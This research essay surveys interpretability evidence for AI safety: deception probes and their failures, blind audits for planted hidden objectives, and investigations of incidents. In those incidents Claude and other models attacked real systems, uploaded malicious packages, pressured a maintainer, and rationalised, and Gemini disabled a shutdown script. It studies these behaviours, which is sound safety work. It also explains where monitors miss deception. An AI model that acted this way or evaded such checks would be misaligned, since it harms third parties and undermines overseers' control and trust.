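These error rates hold for a particular set of inputs and can be completely different for another. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple linear probe missed 14% of attack requests in short prompts, but 99% when the requests were hidden in very long prompts full of code. The probe had been trained on short prompts, and it averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful request that takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens contributes only about one part in 9,000 of the average.

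They then designed a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although it too had been trained only on short prompts. But taking the highest score in a long text gives a detector many more chances to flag something harmless. Another probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

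A change in the situation in which a model deceives can be harder to notice than a change in length. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B in role-playing scenarios and tested it in three new settings. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869, so the activations contained the information and the first probe had learned the wrong direction.

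A probe trained on the same role-playing data detected sandbagging much better, with an AUROC of 0.832, when it used only about 14 of the main directions along which the activations vary. But the researchers needed labelled examples of sandbagging to pick those directions, and a team looking for an unknown danger has no such examples. When a language model picked the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the sandbagging score rose only to 0.662, though one of the insider-trading scores rose from 0.706 to 0.881.

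Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found the same pattern on ten deception datasets. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A generic probe, trained on simple facts that the model stated after being told to act as an honest or a deceptive person, averaged 0.689. On one part of the MASK benchmark it scored 0.374, worse than guessing, because it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

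Training probes on much larger and more varied data can help a lot. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and labelled them by whether the model states something it believes to be false, which is narrower than deception. They tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside their official one. On the model Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 at spotting steps towards the hidden task, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

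They also compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. One was telling the truth, but researchers had trained the goal into the other. The denials looked the same, but a probe told the models apart with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting earlier in 2026, so a failure with one set of probes doesn't show that all probes will fail there.

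Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that their training data is largely artificial and that only 5.5% of it contains any reasoning by the model. The false-alarm rate also matters, because at 3%, with one lie in every 100,000 answers, only about one alarm in 3,200 would be correct.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on one model family also worked on other families, and across languages and ways of prompting the lie. The transfer between languages persisted when the researchers controlled for prompt length, but the transfer between families was more fragile.

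### Changed models and models that notice tests

Developers often train a model further after they have tested it. The new version may represent the same concept along a different direction, and an old probe would then read the wrong signal without warning. Tools like *Delta-Crosscoder* can help find what changed, but with 20–28% of the variance unexplained, a small change could easily go unnoticed. The simplest solution is to repeat the checks on each new version. That takes much more work if the model learns continuously from its users, because it is always changing. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable, which is why Amodei wants developers to treat interpretability results like a hidden test set and be very hesitant to train on them.

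A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested in some of Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests. In another experiment, researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it think it was not being evaluated, and the model behaved worse.

Detectors can also be unreliable if models recognise tests. Researchers collect most of their examples of lying in artificial tests, so a probe trained on them might learn a pattern that appears only when a model both lies and recognises a test. The probe could then miss lies told to real users.

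### Adding checks and claiming less

Amodei and Nanda agree that developers should combine several methods. Suppose the detector from the earlier example passes its alarms to a second detector with the same error rates, and the two make mistakes independently. The second detector flags 90 of the 95 bad cases it receives and only about 10 of the 10,000 good ones, so 90% of the final alarms are right. However, the pair misses about 10 of the 100 bad cases, while the first detector alone misses 5. If the team instead raised an alarm whenever either detector did, it would miss only one bad case in 400 but would have about 20,000 false alarms to deal with.

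Two probes trained on the same artificial lies will probably make overlapping mistakes, so the second may add almost nothing. A probe and a language model that reads the text are more likely to fail on different cases. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

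A team can also make a narrower claim. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a probe made for each, rather than look for a universal detector. Choosing the best of their specialised probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, so the higher figure is an upper limit on what those probes could do. "This probe found no sign that the model lied to customers about refunds" is much easier to support than "the model does not deceive", but it gives no information about sabotage. To justify release, the team would have to address sabotage in another way, for example by giving the model no access to the systems it could damage.

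Checks after release have the advantage of using real inputs. Amodei wants developers to monitor models in live use and publish the problems they find. If a team examines a million randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for that period is three in a million, provided its detector would have caught them. By then people have already been using the model. A company can refund a customer whom the model misled, but the evidence comes too late for harms that nobody can undo, such as someone copying the model's weights.

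## Testing understanding by prediction, blind audits and comparison with simpler methods

An explanation should offer more than a detector, which can be useful even to people who don't know why it works. One way to test this is to give two people the same model, time and ordinary tools, but give only one of them the explanation. If that person can predict, find or change something that the other can't, the explanation provides some understanding of the model. If they do equally well, the explanation adds nothing for that task.

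An explanation doesn't meet this standard just because it feels clear. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is easy to follow, but someone who believed it would wrongly predict what happens when researchers interfere with the steps the model actually used.

### Predicting, finding and changing

testingthewaters suggests a simple test, which is whether an explanation is more informative about a model's behaviour than reading the prompt. Imagine that a team has to predict which of 100 new prompts will make a model more careful. People who only read the prompts get 78 right, and people who also see a test-recognition signal get 80 right. The signal may be very accurate, but it has added only two correct predictions. testingthewaters also wants the inputs to be unfamiliar, and suggests gibberish, jailbreaks and puzzles whose rules the model has to work out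 from the prompt.

Many published scores don't include this comparison. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in sentences. As the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was trained, its score on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tests of this kind. They therefore use the scores to compare NLAs with each other, and don't claim that the scores show NLAs are uniquely useful.

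Tigges and colleagues used short descriptions of neurons to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than they had anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is harder than telling a neuron's usual text from random text, and better evidence of understanding, because the inputs were new. A natural comparison would be text by a writer who had seen the passages that activate the neuron most but not the description.

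An explanation can also help someone change what a model does. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction, which someone could have tried without the explanation. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

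### Four teams and one hidden objective

In a blind audit, one group plants a trait in a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the best-known example. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, a second network that grades a language model's answers during training.

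They planted the objective in two stages. First, they trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

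Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on the other five biases, which its training had never rewarded. This makes the objective a better explanation than a list of habits, because an auditor who had found the objective could have predicted this behaviour, while one who had catalogued all 47 trained habits would have had no reason to expect it.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data.

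This was good evidence that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but much weaker evidence about what white-box access contributed. The three winning teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show which of the two mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success on this task in earlier work depended crucially on the training data. There were also only four teams. If exactly one was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access.

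### Audits by AI agents

AI agents can repeat an audit many times with different tools, which would be expensive with human teams. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same model to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original experiment. The agent could always talk to the model and, depending on the run, could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report showed that the model had knowledge of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so a list of odd behaviours wasn't enough.

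| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All stages of training | Agents won more often | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. NLAs helped the agents make that connection, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

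In the last row of the table, agents with only the first-stage data did better than agents with all of it, because those with all the data assumed that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. So when agents had all the data, an NLA may have helped partly by making up for a poor search strategy. Telling the agent to search the first-stage data would have used far fewer resources than an NLA.

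Parts of the set-up also favoured the NLA. The researchers trained it on the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. The team also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This seems reasonable, and it would also have helped sparse autoencoders if they had found anything.

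The source of the NLA's knowledge is also unclear. Its training text contained none of the invented documents, but both its halves began as copies of the model under audit, which had been trained on them. The NLA may therefore have drawn on knowledge stored in its own weights as well as on the activations. This matters a great deal for a claim that the model was thinking about reward-model biases as it wrote the recipe, though not for an auditor who only wants a lead.

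One model with one planted objective is a narrow test. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and asking the models about them doesn't reveal them. An investigator agent tried to identify the behaviours with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that used another language model to write varied prompts for the target model and relied only on the target's outputs. Tools that examined the target's internals could help, but were less effective.

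*AuditBench* also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which some tools gave good results by themselves but did not improve the agent's audits. An agent might run a tool on the wrong prompts, misread its output or waste time on a false lead. A safety case that cites a tool's accuracy should therefore also show that auditors made better judgements with the tool than without it.

The neurons themselves may be useful to auditors too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They looked for three kinds of planted trait:

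- backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't mention it

They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in these models. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method needs no extra training, but it requires the original model, and outside auditors often have only the final version.

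### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

Researchers plant traits in a model so that they know the right answer and can score an audit. Nobody has a list of the dangerous tendencies that a commercial model picked up by accident. A high score on planted traits is therefore reassuring about accidental ones only if they are about as easy to find.

There are reasons to doubt this. In the hidden-objective experiment, the model had read documents that named and explained its trait, which gave both the NLA and the search tool something to find. A tendency that developed gradually from millions of training examples might not correspond to any phrase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in a model can't be put into words. Their example is a backdoored model that may be unable to describe its own trigger, although other methods can detect it.

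How easily an audit finds a planted behaviour also depends heavily on how researchers planted it. In *AuditBench*, behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations, and training models more effectively not to confess made audits harder. It is therefore hard to guess how easily an audit would find a behaviour that arose naturally.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) leave models with planted hidden objectives off their list of settings likely to be useful whatever one's theory of how interpretability helps safety. They worry that researchers end up studying quirks of these models that won't generalise. However, they consider the search for the hidden objective a good test of whether people can understand a model's internals, and they remain enthusiastic about using sparse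 autoencoders for this kind of work.

A planted trait can be realistic. Ordinary training rewards high scores, so a model could on its own develop an objective like the one Marks and colleagues planted. A method's failure to find planted traits is also more informative than its success, because a method that finds them might still fail on a real model. If natural traits are at least as well hidden as planted ones, a method that misses most planted traits will miss most natural ones too.

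### How simpler methods compare

Interpretability methods can require a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe the activations at one token, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Before doing this, a team should know how much it could learn by reading the transcript, asking the model questions or training an ordinary probe.

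Sparse autoencoders have often done worse than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected that a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features would be more reliable on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern in the activations. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team tested this by using both to detect harmful requests. The probe did better, and the feature-based classifier was particularly weak on unfamiliar data.

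According to the DeepMind team, sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends that researchers who already know what to look for collect examples of it instead.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways to make a model write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (further training on examples). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at this task or at detecting concepts. One of the best detection methods simply subtracted the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

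The comparison with prompting is fair for a developer who wants a model to talk about bridges, but it is less relevant to an investigator who suspects that a model is hiding something, because a prompt works only if the model cooperates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this point about evaluation awareness. When asked whether a conversation was a test, a deceptive model might lie, and an honest one might notice clues it had missed during the conversation.

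Sometimes the right baseline is a random change to the model. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They steered along a probe direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models. This worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a steering method may look safer than it is.

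Newer methods have had mixed results. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were generally better than keyword or similarity searches at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. Neurons may therefore be a good choice when there are no labelled examples yet. NLAs provide a good starting point for models that answer questions about activations, but a simpler method that takes less compute was often competitive with them. It trains a model to reproduce the text leading up to an activation.

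An investigation may not need the model's internals. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. To find out why, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. The explanation let them predict and change the model's behaviour, so it passes the test of understanding. But this method depends on the written reasoning reflecting why the model acts as it does.

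### When a model represents a hazard and ignores it

Finding information inside a model doesn't guarantee that the model acts on it, or that anyone can make it do so. Basu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Interpretability without Actionability*, using 400 short medical cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. A linear probe distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers identified only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). They report this 53-point difference as a "knowledge-action gap".

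The 53-point gap is the difference between two different kinds of measurement. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the cases, while 45.1% is the share of hazards the model caught. A like-for-like comparison would require choosing a threshold for the probe and counting the share of hazards that score above it. If the scores for hazardous and harmless cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with this AUROC would catch about 95% of hazards when it wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, a gap of about 50 points. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would catch about 74%, a gap of about 29 points. The gap is substantial at both thresholds under these assumptions, but its size depends on how many false alarms a hospital would accept.

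The information also may not amount to knowledge the model has. The researchers trained the probe on cases that doctors had labelled, so the probe may have learned part of the medical judgement from those labels. The model's activations might represent the relevant symptoms without representing that they are dangerous.

The attempts to correct the model are more important for safety. Steering with sparse autoencoder features had no effect, even though thousands of features differed significantly between hazardous and harmless cases. Steering along a direction associated with truthfulness corrected 24% of the missed hazards but spoiled 6% of the correct detections. A developer who argued that a model is safe because it represents the danger would be relying on a step that failed in most of these cases.

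Despite the gap, a hospital could still use the probe by running it alongside the model and sending high-scoring cases to a doctor, since this doesn't require the model to act on the information. The evidence would then support the combination of model, probe and doctor, not the model by itself.

A model can also retain information that its behaviour no longer shows. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low test score would make such a model look safe, even though someone might be able to recover the knowledge. A test of behaviour can therefore miss a danger that an internal examination reveals. In the medical case, by contrast, the internal evidence made the model look more capable than it was.

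### The dispute over what to aim for

Results like these have changed what some researchers think the field should aim for. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering, which aims for a nearly complete account of how a network works, to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, a researcher first chooses a goal that matters for safety, such as catching models that secretly work against their developers. The researcher then finds a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal, and tries the simplest methods first, using more complicated ones only if those fail.

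The team's main argument comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it tried to make them reconstruct a model's activations with less error. It succeeded, but could not say what a smaller error meant for anything it cared about. It learned much more from tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a simpler method could outperform an autoencoder. The team now wants exploratory projects to check after a fixed period, often about two weeks, whether their findings help with a real task. It doesn't think that ambitious reverse engineering is useless or that everyone should stop.

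Anthropic's team made a similar change in 2026. Lindsey says it now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the simple method that worked for Gemini will work less often, and there will be fewer alternatives to methods that read activations. Lindsey also cites the growing need to investigate incidents in which models misbehaved.

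The two teams use tasks somewhat differently. The DeepMind team reports that Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but less useful while researchers are still working out what is going on, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much.

A proxy task can go wrong if researchers optimise for it without understanding the model any better. The DeepMind team acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every more carefully planned lie.

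Luck can have a similar effect. If 200 methods each have an independent 50% chance of finding the planted behaviour in any given model, and a team tries them all on 56 models, the best will probably score about 68%, although it is no better than the others. Its score would fall to around 50% on new models. A safety team should therefore ask whether a method's developers had seen the test models, how many other methods they tried, and whether the method still works when someone plants a different kind of trait.

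Critics of the pragmatic programme also have a broader worry that important discoveries rarely come from people looking for a quick application. In the discussion of the DeepMind post, one critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. One reply was that most progress comes from smaller steps. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and its members disagree about how many. But the team thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it.

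Cammarata defends the ambitious programme, arguing that most neurons are readable. If he is right, researchers can study the network directly and use AI agents to run many experiments. Poor results from autoencoders would then be evidence against autoencoders, not against reverse engineering. This is a fair reply to some of the comparisons above, but it doesn't yet show that understanding most neurons lets researchers predict a large model's behaviour better than simpler methods do.

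The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has a more exact standard for the ambitious programme, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) calls the matching sampling principle. For any network design and any degree of precision, there should be a method that uses the network's weights to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs does. The comparison is averaged over networks with random weights. This is a version of the test of understanding, with random sampling as the simpler method for comparison.

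A single artificial neuron shows why predicting behaviour from a model's weights could matter for safety. The neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and "fails" if the sum is above 5. If the inputs are independent and standard normal, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, the sum is also standard normal, so the chance of a failure is about one in 3.5 million. Someone who knows the weights can calculate this immediately, but 10,000 random tests would have a 99.7% chance of showing no failures.

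Real networks are much harder because their neurons affect one another. Showing that each part is harmless isn't enough, since a dangerous behaviour can arise from how the parts interact. Winer's rule for a method of this kind is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the network's components as well as its outputs, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs would not justify assuming that they are correlated in general.

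The group's estimator beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, on average over random weights and with normally distributed inputs. To use the idea on a commercial model, the group would need estimators for more complicated designs and a way to account for the structure that training adds to the weights. It would also have to describe the inputs that real users send, which don't follow a simple formula, and define mathematically which outputs count as catastrophic.

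## How internal evidence has been used in release audits and incident investigations

Anthropic used internal evidence in its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has since used other kinds of it in audits and in investigations of real incidents.

### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its alignment tests, so researchers suppressed representations linked to this recognition and checked whether it misbehaved more. In the similar experiment Amodei described, the model did behave worse, so at least some of its good behaviour depended on whatever the researchers had altered.

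When auditors suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, they would have to compare the result with steering along random directions, as Harabor and colleagues did for backdoors, to show that they altered only recognition. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs normally and in 10% when auditors suppress its recognition of the test. If steering along random directions raises the rate to 9%, nearly all of the increase comes from the general disturbance that steering causes. If random steering leaves the rate at 2%, loss of recognition is a much better explanation.

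If a model misbehaves more in a well-controlled experiment that suppresses its recognition of tests, its original scores made it look too well behaved. The increase still doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour outside tests, because the scenarios were written to provoke the model and real users may rarely create such situations. If misbehaviour doesn't increase, the model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised the tests through a mechanism the researchers didn't suppress.

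### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

In its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into sentences that are sometimes false. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined runs where the model chose not to blackmail and never mentioned a test. The NLA's descriptions still included sentences like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

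In a test of destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never expressed any. They showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Test awareness doesn't imply that the model is faking good behavior. SWE-bench Verified, for example, measures coding skill and offers little opportunity to pretend to be harmless.

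Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no correct answers to compare these figures with. They checked whether the figures varied as expected. The figures were higher on tests than in real use, and they fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. These checks could easily have failed, so passing them is some evidence that the figures are right. But an NLA that merely responded to contrived-looking text would also pass both, even if the model had drawn no conclusion from the text.

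An intervention could help separate these possibilities. The team tried one on a rhyming couplet about a carrot, which Opus 4.6 normally ended with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", and edited related words, in the NLA's description of an earlier point in the poem. They then steered the model with the difference, as in the experiment with odd numbers. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". In the blackmail test, a team could change "constructed scenario" to "real emergency" in the same way and count how often the model blackmailed someone.

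Anthropic describes these readings as part of its audits but doesn't attribute a release decision to them. They would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden motives. In the audit of the model with a planted objective, AI agents with an NLA but without the training data found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without an NLA. The NLA improved detection, but agents using it still missed the objective at least 85% of the time.

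### A fault that researchers could find in the training data

The audit of Opus 4.6 also produced a finding that was much easier to check. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, which had seemed an obvious trigger. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian.

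Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five conversations that had each switched to a different language, and found that the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it. This led them to malformed training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

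The NLA's account of the user's first language could have been fabricated, but the mismatched prompts and answers were in the training data, and anyone with access to the data could confirm that without relying on the NLA. The most direct way to test whether they caused the switching would be to train a version of the model without those examples. The finding gave Anthropic a problem it could fix, even if the NLA's account of the model's thoughts was wrong.

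### How Anthropic revised its account of what models believed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a secret piece of text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

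The July account described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards that view, and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The investigators read the model's written reasoning, interrupted copies of the run with questions, and replayed parts of it with altered evidence. They also examined activations. The main conclusions about the first three incidents drew on these methods as follows:

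| Conclusion | Transcripts, questions and replays | Model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 read the evidence in a biased way | Separate copies judged 79% of the system outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, it did so for 1%. | Not needed |
| Mythos 5 was reckless | At one decision point, signs of a real system raised statements that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. | Not needed |
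| Mythos 5's statements may not have matched its internal state | It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers described as private, against 13% otherwise. | NLA and T-lens readings, which Anthropic calls weakly suggestive |
| An unreleased research model also read the evidence in a biased way | Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, against 31% during the run. | NLA readings that suggested rationalisation in a few answers |
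| Opus 4.7 thought it had permission to attack a real company | It said the company was real in 89% of answers and claimed permission in 75%. A notice forbidding access cut contact with the system from 69% of replays to 23%. | Not used |

The replays also showed that Mythos 5's recklessness had limits. One unambiguous line stating that a host was on the public internet stopped every attempt to upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated route instead. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity led it to continue. These are causal findings about the prompt, and they did not require interpreting any activations.

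### What the internal readings added

The claim that Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state depends most on internal evidence. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The NLA provided separate evidence, with 44 of its 234 descriptions (19%) indicating that something was real at points where the model explicitly referred to a simulation.

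Anthropic reports no matched control for the 19%, such as the rate in exercises where the environment really was simulated. If the NLA output included "real" in 18% of those cases, the result from the incident would be unremarkable. The word is also ambiguous. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, while the NLA output referred to a "real" Stripe page. This might reflect a hidden belief that the page belonged to Stripe, or just that a proper payment page had loaded instead of an error message.

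The signs of rationalisation have a similar problem. When Mythos 5 told investigators that its environment was simulated and its actions harmless, the NLA gave a stable signal of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers. Some descriptions referred to the model "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for its view and would probably have continued, so such a description may only summarise the text.

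When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the research model said no in 225 of 300 answers, but it carried on anyway in 210 of those 225. The NLA gave the rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210. For comparison, Anthropic looked at answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal. Only 15 of the 225 answers are clear examples of stopping, although Anthropic may have included answers to other questions. If the signal were as common in those 15 answers as in the 210, there would be a 48% chance of finding none.

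Anthropic calls the internal results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own, which seems right. It says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most in practice, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Without the internal readings, the evidence for bias and recklessness would still be strong, as would the case for the main practical response, adding new pre-release tests, including an exercise with no permitted solution.

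### The UK institute's replays

In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. AISI had tested several models, but Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. These came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure them into accepting it.

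Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this case for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work to save space, so the team edited the summary that Mythos 5 would have seen just before it submitted the code. Up to 16 edits stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. A simulator then supplied the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

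With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when asked separately after about four edits, it was more likely than not to say that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25. Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. But when the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

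This is good evidence that the information was available to Mythos 5 and didn't stop it, but it doesn't show whether the model failed to consider harm while working on the task or represented the harm and carried on. A clear internal reading could help to decide between these, which would matter for training. If the model didn't consider harm, it needs to do so during long tasks, but if it represented the harm and carried on, it needs to give harm more weight.

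Järviniemi and colleagues relied on replays, answers to questions and written reasoning. They acknowledge that the answers and reasoning come from the models under investigation and are hard to verify.

The institute's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also behavioural. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unsanctioned attack activity from it than from GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In the later comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% that the results of its actions were fabricated. The results were indeed fabricated, so it is hard to say what the model would do on the real internet. Google's Gemini probes, described earlier, do use internal evidence in a deployed system, but they detect harmful requests from users and aren't evidence about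 Gemini's own motives.

### Better alignment or better recognition

Newer Claude models did much better in the institute's wider evaluation, which placed models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer models also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether alignment improved or the models got better at recognising the test.

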